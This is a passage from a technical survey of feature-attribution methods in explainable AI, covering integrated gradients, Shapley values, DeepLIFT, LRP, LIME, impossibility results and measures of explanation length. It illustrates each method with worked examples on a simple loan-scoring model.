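2. Draw a straight line from the baseline to the input. A point on it is *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′), with α going from 0 to 1.
3. At each point on the line, compute the gradient for each feature.
4. Average each feature's gradients along the line and multiply by the feature's total change.

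As a formula:

IGᵢ = (*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*xᵢ* dα

The method is complete because of the fundamental theorem of calculus. Over a tiny step along the line from baseline to input, each feature contributes its gradient times its own small change, and these contributions sum to the change in output. Adding up a feature's contributions over all the steps gives its share of the whole change in output.

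Applying integrated gradients to the lending model requires letting the marks take fractional values, and the formula with M + D − MD gives a score for these. Along the line from the spotless applicant to the refused one, every mark equals α. The gradient for the missed payment is 30 × (1 − D), which on this line equals 30 × (1 − α). It falls steadily from 30 to 0, so its average is 15. The same calculation gives an average of 15 for the debt. The gradients for short history and low income stay at 15 and 5. Integrated gradients therefore gives the same four numbers as the Shapley formula.

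The plain gradient at the refused applicant is 0, 0, 15 and 5, the same as the single removals. It leaves out the 30 points because the score no longer changes with either mark when both are fully on. Integrated gradients includes those points because it also uses gradients from earlier on the line, where the score still changes with the marks.

The two complete methods agree here because the formula never multiplies a feature by itself. They can differ on other models. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the whole output of 1 to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values give each number ½, because the output stays at 0 until both numbers have changed from their baseline values. Both answers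 are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them "somewhat subjective". Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, likewise found that on tabular data the methods coincide in some common situations and differ in others.

A computer has to approximate the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. With 20 points on the lending model, their formula gives 14.25 each to the missed payment and the debt, and all the contributions add up to 48.5. Additive completeness helps a developer catch this kind of arithmetic error, because a total of 48.5 instead of 50 shows that the sum needs more points.

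### The same requirement under other names

Other methods make the contributions add up by passing the output back through a network, layer by layer. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced one such method, DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on a reference input, and records how much each internal unit's activity differs between the two. It then works backwards, multiplying together the ratios of output change to input change at each step. The paper's term for additive completeness is "summation-to-delta", where delta is the difference in output between the two runs.

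These ratios solve the problem of flat regions. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. For an input of 2, the gradient is 0. DeepLIFT uses a ratio of ½ and multiplies it by the input's change of 2, so the input gets credit for the full rise of 1.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output instead of a difference. It divides each unit's share of the output, called relevance, among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each supplied. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes the governing principle as conservation, meaning that the total relevance stays constant from layer to layer. If a network computed the lending score, LRP would have 60 points to divide. It could assign 30 to the units for the OR, 15 to the short history and 5 to the low income, but the starting 10 belongs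 to no feature. Real networks have such constants, called biases, in every layer. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows that a common version of LRP satisfies additive completeness when a network has no biases and its units turn an input of 0 into an output of 0.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, expressed several of these methods with one formula. SHAP's version of the requirement, called "local accuracy", is that a starting value φ₀ plus all the attributions equals *f*(*x*). For the lending model with a spotless baseline, φ₀ is 10. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves again that only one attribution satisfies local accuracy and two other axioms, one of which is consistency.

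| Method | Name of the requirement | What the contributions add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | completeness | output minus output at the baseline |
| DeepLIFT | summation-to-delta | output minus output at the reference input |
| LRP | conservation | the output, in every layer, if biases take no share |
| SHAP | local accuracy | output minus the starting value φ₀ |

DeepLIFT aims for additive completeness, but Ancona and colleagues show that its basic version loses this property when a network multiplies two signals together, as many networks for text did at the time. Sundararajan and colleagues object to DeepLIFT and LRP for another reason. When two networks compute the same function with different internal wiring, either method may give them different attributions for the same input. This is a defect if the attribution is supposed to describe which inputs drive the output,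 but it might not matter to someone studying the wiring itself.

### What a balanced sum leaves open

With four features, additive completeness is one equation in four unknowns, so we could choose any three attributions freely and set the fourth to make the total 50.

Even methods with a sound derivation can divide the total differently. Integrated gradients follows a straight line, but another path could switch on the missed payment first and then the high debt, which would give the missed payment 30 points and the debt 0. Switching them on in the opposite order would reverse the attributions. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that all path methods satisfy completeness, although they may violate symmetry, the requirement that two features with identical roles and values get equal attributions. A lender could therefore attribute all 30 points to either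 the missed payment or the debt, and the explanation would still satisfy completeness.

Symmetry excludes both of those accounts, and researchers have looked for sets of axioms that only one method satisfies. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients and supply replacements. One replacement combines completeness, linearity, a condition stronger than symmetry, and a rule that features the model ignores get zero.

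Attributions that add up correctly can also credit features that the model never uses. When SHAP treats a feature as absent, it can average the model's output over training examples that match the input on the remaining features. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an applicant whose value for every feature is unique in the data. Once one feature is fixed, only the applicant's own record matches, so the first feature fixed gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature an equal share, even if the model ignores it. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, they trained a linear model that ignored seven of its ten features. This version of SHAP gave non-zero attributions to all seven. Baseline Shapley, which replaces absent features with fixed baseline values as in the loan calculation above, gave them zero.

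The Shapley values of the lending model have a more basic limitation. They are 15, 15, 15 and 5, the same numbers as in the false account in the first section. They are correct as averages over all 24 orders, but a reader can easily mistake them for the points that each fact adds, because they sum so neatly.

### The choice of baseline

Additive completeness fixes the total only after someone has chosen the baseline, which is why *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) writes the property as "*x*′-complete". Here are the Shapley values for the refused applicant against three different baselines:

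| Baseline applicant | Score | Points to explain | Missed payment | High debt | Short history | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none of the four marks | 10 | 50 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| high debt only | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| missed payment and low income | 45 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

In all three rows, the contributions add up to the total difference. The last row compares the refused applicant with one the lender would have narrowly accepted, and the short credit history accounts for the whole difference between them. In the comparison with a spotless applicant, it accounts for less than a third.

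Researchers sometimes avoid picking one baseline by averaging over many. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) states that the attributions must then sum to the output minus the average output over the baselines. If half the comparison group had no marks and half had only high debt, the average score would be 25. The attributions would be 7.5, 7.5, 15 and 5, which sum to 35. The lender still has to decide who belongs in the group.

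For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a near-zero score and no signal, such as a black picture. A near-zero score alone isn't enough, because a slightly altered photograph of a microscope may also score zero for "elephant", and traces of the microscope could end up in the attributions. With a black baseline, black pixels always get zero attribution, even if the model recognised an object by its blackness, because integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between input and baseline.

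### The right sum for every subset

Additive completeness requires only that all the attributions together add up to the fall in output when every feature is removed. Ancona and colleagues extend it to smaller sets with a property called *sensitivity-n*. Attributions satisfy this property if, for every set of exactly *n* features, the attributions of those features add up to the fall in output when they are removed. If *n* is the total number of features, this is additive completeness. If *n* is 1, each attribution must equal the fall in output when its feature alone is removed.

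The lending model cannot satisfy both ends of this range. Sensitivity-1 forces the attributions to be 0, 0, 15 and 5, and their sum is 20 instead of 50. Checking every possible set of marks gives the following:

| Marks removed together | Number of sets | Sets where Shapley values are right | Sets where single-removal values are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
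| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Shapley values, which are complete, are correct for 7 of the 15 sets. They are wrong whenever a set contains exactly one of the two overlapping causes. The single-removal values leave out 30 points but are correct for 11 sets, failing only when a set contains both causes. No choice of numbers would be correct for every set, because an attribution with one number per feature cannot record that two features overlap.

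Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they studied, including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and removal of single features, satisfy sensitivity-*n* for every *n* only if the model behaves linearly. To measure how badly the property fails, they drew a hundred random subsets of each size for each of a thousand inputs per dataset, and correlated the summed attributions with the actual falls in output when those features were removed. Removal of single features did best on small subsets and became steadily worse as the subsets grew. Integrated gradients better captured the combined effects of many features. On a very shallow network for film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlation was near its maximum for almost every subset size, apparently because the network treated each word independently of the others.

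### Amounts and rates

The gradient and a complete attribution can rank features differently even when no features interact. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with $100,000 put into an investment that grows by a factor of 1.05 over ten years and $1,000 put into one that grows by a factor of 10. The gradients are the growth factors, 1.05 and 10, which show that an extra dollar would earn more in the second investment. The complete attributions are the amounts each investment contributes to the final capital, $105,000 and $10,000, so the first ranks higher.

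Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that one heatmap generally cannot satisfy both "weak dependence" and "completeness" for piecewise linear models, which include many neural networks. These models divide the input space into regions, and within each region the output is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Weak dependence requires the heatmap to stay the same throughout a region, since the model applies the same rule there. Their completeness is looser than the additive kind, because it requires only that the output, or its difference from the baseline output, can be computed in some way from the heatmap and the input.

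The proof is by counting. With *D* features, the rule in a region consists of *D* weights and a constant, which makes *D* + 1 numbers, but a heatmap has only *D*. Two different rules must therefore share a heatmap. With one feature, for instance, a heatmap that shows the slope is 3 for both 3*x* + 2 and 3*x* + 7, although their outputs at *x* = 1 are 5 and 10. The argument also requires the heatmap to vary continuously with the rule. Otherwise a heatmap could encode two numbers in the digits of a single number, though it would be unreadable. A baseline helps only if the constants cancel, as they do when the input and the baseline lie in the same region.

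Integrated gradients keeps completeness and gives up weak dependence, with odd results. Srinivas and Fleuret take a model that returns *x*₁ + 3*x*₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0):

| Input | Rule at the input | Attribution of *x*₁ | Attribution of *x*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
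| (2, 2) | 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (4, 4) | 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ | 10 | 6 | 16 |

The model is three times as sensitive to *x*₁ as to *x*₂ at all three inputs, but the ranking of the features reverses between the top and bottom rows. This happens because the line from the baseline to each input passes through the region where the other rule applies, and most of the line to the nearest input lies in that region.

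Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the impossibility by attributing part of the output to the network's biases as well as to the input. This "full-gradient" satisfies both requirements for networks built from rectified linear units. But it contains an extra number for every bias, and once they merge everything into a single heatmap, the impossibility applies again.

### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues ask what anyone can safely infer from a complete attribution. They imagine a user who sees the attributions but not the model, and who has to choose between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near an input. For example, a borrower might want to know whether paying off some debt would lower or raise the refusal score.

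The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if its attribution for a sum of models is the sum of its attributions for the individual models. The theorem assumes that the class of possible models contains piecewise linear functions with enough pieces, a condition that neural networks easily meet. It also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the hypotheses concern.

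Suppose the user has a procedure that uses attributions to choose between the two hypotheses. For each hypothesis, the procedure has a lowest chance of being right across all models for which that hypothesis is true. Under these assumptions, the two lowest chances add up to at most 1. A coin toss already achieves 1, so no procedure can guarantee a higher total.

An example with one feature shows how the proof works. Suppose a borrower owes $50,000 and the baseline is no debt. In model A, the refusal score rises steadily from 10 at the baseline to 60 at $50,000, and keeps rising beyond that. In model B, it rises from 10 at the baseline to 70 at $40,000, then falls by one point per $1,000, reaching 60 at $50,000. A complete method must attribute 50 points to the debt in both models. Yet paying off $5,000 would lower the score to 55 in model A and raise it to 65 in model B.

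With several features, the proof can use a model that adds up such functions, one per feature. SHAP and integrated gradients then give each feature the change in its own function between the baseline and the input. Changing the functions away from the input can give every attribution any desired value without affecting the model's behavior near the input. So models that satisfy different hypotheses can have the same attributions, and any procedure based only on the attributions must return the same verdict, or the same probability of each verdict, for both.

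This result concerns the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested them on trained networks, with tasks such as recourse (finding a change that would improve the outcome) and detecting spurious features. SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing. Plain gradients, which are not complete, could do well on questions about very small changes to the input.

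They advise defining the question first and then answering it by running the model on many altered inputs. This simple approach can beat more complicated attribution methods. In the debt example, one extra run at $45,000 answers the question. The advice is less useful to a borrower, who usually cannot run the lender's model and has to rely on the numbers the lender provides.

### Replies and later results

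*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising, saying it only shows that linear summaries fail on highly non-linear models. This understates the result, since model B has only a single bend. The paper also points out that attributions fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that giving a number to each group instead of each feature can fix this. For the lending model, we could give 30 to "missed payment or high debt" as a group, 15 to the short history and 5 to the low income. These numbers sum to 50 and correctly predict the effect of removing any combination of the groups, but they don't give the effect of clearing the debt alone.

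*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) represents what a user already knows as a class of models that might be in use. The prediction rules out some of these models, and the explanation may rule out more. The paper defines an explanation as informative if the models that remain can produce fewer patterns of predictions on a random sample of other inputs than the models that remained before the explanation.

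By this definition, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any size, but informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but informative for functions with small gradients and little curvature. Günther and colleagues conclude that the problem is less the algorithms than the attempt to explain arbitrarily complex models one prediction at a time. No finite number of explanations solves this problem. They think it matters less for debugging than for legal settings, where people expect to be able to rely on the explanations they receive.

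The lending model shows why such background knowledge matters. If the refused applicant knew that the lender used a plain scorecard with no interactions, they could work out the score of all sixteen kinds of applicant from the contributions of 15, 15, 15 and 5 and the score of 60. Without that knowledge, they couldn't tell whether someone who cleared the debt would get a loan, because the same numbers fit both a plain scorecard, which would grant it, and the actual model, which would refuse it.

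Other recent work extends the negative results. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. The paper uses "complete" in yet another sense, to mean that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. If missed payments and high debt nearly always occur together, two equally accurate models may rely on different features, one on missed payments and the other on debt. A faithful ranking must then change from one model to the other. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects cases of misleading SHAP scores in classification, regression and differentiable models, and argues that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of many publications that relied on the SHAP tool.

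Complete attributions can divide the difference between a model's output for an input and its output for a stated baseline among the input's features, using a stated rule. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a protein. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score and unbonded pairs contributed −3%. These percentages are meaningful only because the contributions add up to a fixed total.

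Contributions that add up to a model's output describe the model, not the world its data came from. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that Shapley values, integrated gradients and LRP all give weight to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model use another feature. Suppose a lender records each borrower's total debt and mortgage, only the debt outside the mortgage predicts default, and the model subtracts the mortgage from the total. The mortgage would get a non-zero attribution even though its size is unrelated to default. That attribution would correctly describe the model, which does use the mortgage, but a borrower would be wrong to take it as evidence that large mortgages cause defaults.

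## Conciseness and what it costs

Even when contributions add up, there can be too many to read. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of gene expression data, which often has an extremely large number of features, and a complete attribution has a number for each one. Most methods therefore shorten their explanations, and researchers need a way to measure how short an explanation is.

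### Measures of length

The simplest measure is the number of features with non-zero attributions, which *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) uses to measure complexity. The count is 4 for the refused applicant, whose Shapley values are 15, 15, 15 and 5. This measure is crude, because an attribution of 0.001 adds as much to the count as an attribution of 15. Researchers can instead ignore attributions below a threshold, but then they have to choose the threshold.

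Bhatt and colleagues look at how evenly the attributions are spread. They divide the absolute size of each attribution by the total to get its share, and take the entropy of the shares:

pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σ |φⱼ|

entropy = − Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when a single feature has the whole attribution. It is highest when all the shares are equal, and such an explanation counts as complex even if it is faithful. The refused applicant's shares are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, with an entropy of 1.31. The maximum for four features is ln 4, or 1.39, so this explanation is almost as spread out as it can be. Sun makes the similar point that a list of only the highest-scoring features is still hard to take in when the scores are nearly equal.

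Entropy and the number of features can rank explanations differently. Suppose one explanation has two features with equal shares, and another has ten features, one with a share of 0.91 and nine with 0.01 each. The second has lower entropy (0.50 against 0.69), although it lists five times as many features. It is simpler for someone who reads only the top line, but not for someone who has to check every line. Subhash and colleagues call entropy computationally convenient but doubt that it always matches people's idea of complexity.

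Neither measure involves running the model, so a false explanation can do very well on both. *Effective complexity*, which Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez introduced, does involve the model. It is the smallest number *k* such that we can keep the *k* highest-ranking features at their actual values, let all the others vary, and still have an average error below a chosen tolerance ε:

*k*\* = smallest *k* with E[ loss( *f*(*x*), *f*(*x* with all but the top *k* features redrawn) ) ] < ε

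Suppose each of the other marks is on or off with equal chance, the loss is the absolute error in points, and the tolerance is 3 points. Here are three attributions for the refused applicant, in the order missed payment, high debt, short history, low income:

| Attribution | Non-zero features | Entropy | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 15, 15, 5 (Shapley values) | 4 | 1.31 | 2 or 3 |
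| 0, 0, 15, 5 (single removals) | 2 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 0, 50 (everything to low income) | 1 | 0 | 3 or 4 |

The last attribution is absurd, yet it is the most concise by the first two measures. It ranks last by effective complexity, because fixing the low income leaves the score largely uncertain. The Shapley values have an effective complexity of 2 or 3, depending on how a three-way tie for first place is broken. If the missed payment and the short history come first, only the low income can still change the score, and the average error is 2.5 points. If the missed payment and the high debt come first, the average error is 10 points, so a third feature is needed.

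The result also depends on how the other features vary. If nine in ten of the lender's applicants had a short history and nine in ten had a low income, the missed payment alone would predict the applicant's score with an average error of 2 points. *Sufficiency is Relative* proves this kind of dependence for explanations in general: whether an explanation contains enough information is always relative to a distribution of inputs, which someone has to specify. (A stricter requirement, that the prediction hold for every possible value of the other features, leads to guaranteed reasons.)

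All of these measures are in current use. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, combines the attributions of related features, then computes effective complexity, entropy and the fraction of features above a threshold.

Rules need other measures. Subhash and colleagues list several for sets of if-then rules, including the number of rules, the number of conditions in the widest rule and the total number of conditions. Two rules reproduce every decision of the lending model:

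- If there is a missed payment and a short history, refuse.
- If there is high debt and a short history, refuse.

Everyone else gets the loan. This set has a size of 2, a maximum width of 2 and four conditions in total, but only three distinct facts. Subhash and colleagues also describe "cognitive chunks", a measure that counts the distinct concepts a reader has to keep in mind.

Counting conditions doesn't measure how hard a rule is to read. "Refuse unless there is neither a missed payment nor high debt, or the history is not short" is one rule with three conditions, and it gives the same decisions, but most people would have to read it twice. None of the measures accounts for what the reader already knows, either. A loan officer may read "high debt" as a single fact, while an applicant may need to ask which debts count and how much is too much.

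### Omission and simplification

If the lender lists only the two facts with the highest Shapley values, the list accounts for 30 of the refused applicant's 50 added points. With three facts, it accounts for 45.

These totals depend on how the attribution divides the points. A missed payment and a short history produce 45 of the 50 points by themselves, because the missed payment would have added the 15 points attributed to the debt anyway. Leaving out the debt therefore doesn't hinder a lender who wants to reproduce the score, but it makes the explanation much less useful to an applicant who wants to know what to fix.

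Leaving out true parts of an explanation makes it less complete, but what remains is still true. In *On the Tradeoff Between Correctness and Completeness in Argumentative Explainable AI*, Potyka, Yin and Toni represent explanations as graphs in which features support or attack a decision, such as approving a loan. A graph is correct if every supporter raises the model's confidence in the decision and every attacker lowers it. Even an empty graph passes this test, so they argue that correctness alone is not meaningful.

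Replacing the model's rule with a simpler one reduces faithfulness rather than completeness. "Refuse anyone with a short credit history" covers every applicant, but it is wrong about two of the sixteen kinds of applicant. Describing the OR as two separate additions of 15 points is another such simplification.

An omission can mislead people as badly as a false rule. If the lender's letter mentions only the missed payment and the short history, the applicant may assume that the score would fall without the missed payment, when in fact it would stay at 60 because of the debt. Each statement in the letter is true, but the applicant has mistaken a partial list for a full one. The lender could prevent this by adding a few words to say that the list is partial.

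A simplification can also be harmless. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that science is full of deliberate falsehoods. The ideal gas law treats the particles of a gas as if they did not interact, and the London Tube map draws winding tunnels as straight lines. Sullivan contrasts these with a Dutch nitrogen pollution model from 2021. To save computation, it treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the distortion was later removed.

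Sullivan borrows a criterion from the philosophy of science, the "minimalist" view of idealisation, which says that an explanation may distort only what makes no difference to the thing it explains. Interactions between particles make almost no difference to a gas at low pressure and high temperature, so the ideal gas law, which ignores them, is acceptable there. It fails at high pressure, where physicists use another law.

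This criterion works well on the lending model. An explanation can treat low income as irrelevant, because the five points never change a decision, but it cannot treat the missed payment and the debt as separate additions, because someone who clears only the debt would then wrongly expect a loan. Sullivan finds that the leading attribution and counterfactual methods often fail the criterion. But applying the criterion requires knowing what makes a difference, and for a large network this is usually what the explanation was supposed to establish.

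Another option is to change the model. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) uses a language model's learned representation of text in a simple classifier whose predictions rest on stored training examples. One version finds the *k* examples most similar to the input and takes a majority vote. If *k* is fifteen, showing the user all fifteen examples is faithful but long. Showing only the nearest three is shorter, but two of them may have voted against the decision. If the classifier itself uses only three examples, the explanation is both short and complete, though the classifier may be less accurate.

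Su and colleagues tested these classifiers with seven language models on two tasks, detecting toxic speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another. In most comparisons, the classifiers performed about as well as the original models. However, the examples explain the classifier's decision, which can differ from the original model's.

### LIME and the price of a feature

LIME puts an explicit price on length. It creates many altered versions of the input, runs the original model on each of them, and gives more weight to the versions that are closest to the input. Then it looks for the simple model *g* with the lowest value of

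loss(*g*, *f*, near *x*) + λ × Ω(*g*)

The loss measures how far *g* is from the original model *f*. Ω is the complexity of *g*, such as the number of non-zero coefficients in a weighted sum or the depth of a decision tree. λ sets the penalty for each unit of complexity.

We can work this out for the lending model, using all sixteen kinds of applicant with equal weight. The best weighted sum of all four marks has coefficients of 15, 15, 15 and 5, and its score is off by 7.5 points for every applicant, which is an average squared error of 56.25. This is the price of using a sum to imitate an OR, and a longer list of single features wouldn't reduce it. Leaving out features then adds to the error:

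| Features kept | Squared error | Total at λ = 10 | Total at λ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 56.25 | 96.25 | 296.25 |
| all but low income | 62.5 | 92.5 | 242.5 |
| two of those three | 118.75 | 138.75 | 238.75 |
| one of those three | 175 | 185 | 235 |
| none | 231.25 | 231.25 | 231.25 |

With a penalty of 10 per feature, the best explanation has three features, and with a penalty of 60 it has none. No penalty makes a list of one or two features the single best explanation, because the missed payment, the debt and the short history each reduce the error by 56.25, so either all three are worth including or none is. A user who wants exactly two features has to limit the number directly, and the choice of which two is then arbitrary.

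Such limits are common. *LEMON* (2021), a variant of LIME for models that decide whether two records describe the same thing, shows at most five features by default. In its experiment with different limits, faithfulness hardly changed as long as the limit was at least three, but dropped at very low limits. The experiment covered only one small model and one dataset.

The fit that LIME reports does not reliably show how much an explanation has lost by being shortened. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez trained a decision tree to identify which of twelve copyists wrote a passage of the Avila Bible, and used LIME to explain one of its predictions. With the original features, LIME put the features the tree had used at the top of its ranking and correctly showed whether each one counted for or against the prediction, but its R² was only 0.13 (1 is a perfect fit). They then overwrote three randomly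 chosen features with a meaningless value. The R² rose to 0.39, but LIME misidentified which features counted for and against the prediction.

### Optimising several properties together

Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, extend the idea of a price to other properties. Their paper, presented at a 2025 conference on uncertainty in AI, proposes "property optimized explanations", or POE. The user picks the properties and their weights, and a computer finds the attributions that minimise the weighted sum of losses:

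E\* = argmin over E of Σ λₚ × Lₚ(E; *f*), summed over the properties *p*

They use four properties:

| Property | What the loss penalises |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | squared distance between the attributions and the model's gradient |
| Robustness | differences between the explanations of different inputs, especially similar ones |
| Smoothness | different attributions for similar features of one input, such as neighbouring pixels |
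| Complexity | total absolute size of the attributions |

(They also test a second definition of faithfulness, which compares the model's output with a prediction made from the attributions.)

The complexity loss uses the total size of the attributions instead of the number that are non-zero because total size is much easier to optimise, but this also shrinks the attributions that remain. For the refused applicant, the lending score's gradient is 0, 0, 15 and 5. If we use only faithfulness and complexity, with ten times as much weight on complexity, the best attributions are 0, 0, 10 and 0. The penalty omits the low income and also falsely lowers the attribution for the short history from 15 to 10. To get a shorter list without distortion, a user would have to use the penalty to choose the features and then restore their original attributions.

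Tadesse and colleagues state that the four properties cannot all be optimal at once unless the model is linear. A perfectly faithful explanation must equal the gradient at every input, and a perfectly robust one must be the same at every input, so an explanation can be both only if the gradient is the same everywhere, as it is in a linear model.

A model must be linear for all four losses to reach zero together, but linearity is not sufficient. For example, the linear score 15 × (short history) + 5 × (low income) has attributions of 15 and 5, which are perfectly faithful and robust for every applicant. But the complexity loss would be lower if both numbers were smaller, and the smoothness loss would be lower if they were closer together, assuming we count the two features as similar. All four losses reach zero only for a model that gives everyone the same score. A linear model therefore removes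 the conflict between faithfulness and robustness but not the one between faithfulness and conciseness.

Tadesse and colleagues compared POE with four other methods on mathematical functions of three variables, such as sums of cubes, sines and exponentials, with a grid of a million inputs. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over points near the input, and LIME fits a weighted sum to such points. Both have a setting for how far away the points can be. AGG combines existing explanations in the best proportions it can find. MOFAE uses a genetic algorithm to produce a collection of explanations with different trade-offs.

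For most functions, only POE produced explanations across the whole range of best possible trade-offs between faithfulness and robustness. Changing the distance setting of SmoothGrad or LIME did not reliably trade one for the other. On the sum of cubes, a larger distance made SmoothGrad less faithful and no more robust, and on the exponential function it could worsen both. AGG was limited by the explanations it had to combine. With complexity added as a third property, MOFAE missed many of the low-complexity explanations for one of the functions, while POE covered the range of trade-offs between faithfulness and complexity.

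POE's win here is not very surprising, because the comparison uses the same losses that POE minimises. The version of LIME in the experiments also has no complexity penalty, so the results don't show that POE shortens explanations better than LIME normally would. The experiment with a large image network left complexity out because the version of POE that can handle new inputs does not support it. The more useful result is probably the control POE gives users, who can see what weight each property received instead of changing a distance setting without knowing what effect it will have.

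### How much a short explanation must get wrong

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) looks for limits that apply to every method of shortening explanations, because any single method could turn out to be a poor one. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model, and measures how complex each is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

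The central theorem is that an explanation must differ from the model on at least one input if its complexity, measured as the length of its shortest program, is lower than the model's by more than a fixed constant. If the explanation agreed with the model on every input, its program would also compute the model, so the model's complexity could not exceed the explanation's by more than that constant.

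This is a weak limit, because the one input might never occur in practice. Nobody can calculate it for a particular network either, since no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general. Rao also interprets the measure as the mental effort needed to understand a function, which is doubtful. A few lines of code can produce the digits of π, but someone who reads the code still can't say what the thousandth digit is.

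Rao obtains a stronger limit for random functions. Suppose a model takes 20 yes-or-no features, and a coin toss sets its answer to each of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. There are far fewer short programs than such models, so for nearly all of these models, every short explanation gets at least a quarter of the inputs wrong. Rao states this for explanations almost as long as the full table of answers, but the proof works only up to about 18% of that length, or roughly 189,000 bits here, which is still far longer than anyone would read. However, lending decisions aren't random, and a trained model is useful only because its answers follow patterns.

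Rao gives an upper limit on how long an explanation needs to be for functions whose output changes gradually. We can divide the input space into small cubes and state one output for each. With ten divisions per feature, two features need 100 cubes and ten features need 10 billion. A cleverer explanation may be much shorter. Rao also states a lower limit for all such functions, but it can't hold for all of them, because "the score is always 40" perfectly explains a constant function, however many features there are.

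Rao concludes that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error all at once. The conclusion depends on capabilities being unrestricted, because Rao also proves that a simple enough model has a perfect explanation that is equally simple.

The form of an explanation also limits how accurate it can be. *Sum-of-Parts* proves that for some simple polynomials, any explanation with one number per feature has a minimum total error, summed over every set of features that someone could insert. In the paper's calculations, this minimum grew roughly exponentially with the number of features. For the lending model, we can work out by hand that the minimum is 120 points across the sixteen sets of marks, whichever four numbers we choose.

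### Where a short explanation costs little

*Sum-of-Parts* also proves that an explanation of a polynomial can have no error if it gives one number for each term and assigns that number to the group of features in the term. For the lending model, this gives 30 for the missed payment, 30 for the high debt, −30 for the two together, 15 for the short history and 5 for the low income. The explanation is now exact, but it has five numbers instead of four, and one is a negative correction that most applicants would find baffling. Potyka and colleagues describe the same problem with their graphs, where adding joint effects makes an explanation more complete but can make it incomprehensible.

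Grouping the two overlapping causes under a single concept avoids this. If the 30 points belong to "repayment concerns", meaning a missed payment, high debt or both, the list has only three entries and is still exactly right for all sixteen kinds of applicant. However, the applicant has to learn what "repayment concerns" means. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez compare an explanation's features to an alphabet and the explanation method to a grammar, and argue that improving either can improve the explanation.

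Some groupings work less well. *Explaining a Series of Models* adds up the attributions within each group. If every feature belongs to exactly one group, the total stays the same, so the shorter list is still additively complete. But large contributions within a group can cancel out. A group whose features contribute 40 and −38 points would appear as 2, and a reader might think those features hardly mattered.

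Sometimes the reader's question covers only part of what the model does. The two refusal rules above can omit income and still be exact because they explain the decision, not the score. Local explanations narrow the question differently, by describing only the model's behavior near one input. For example, the single-removal values exactly describe how the refused applicant's score responds when one mark changes, but not when the applicant clears both the missed payment and the debt. A local explanation can therefore be short and faithful as long as the reader knows which inputs it covers.

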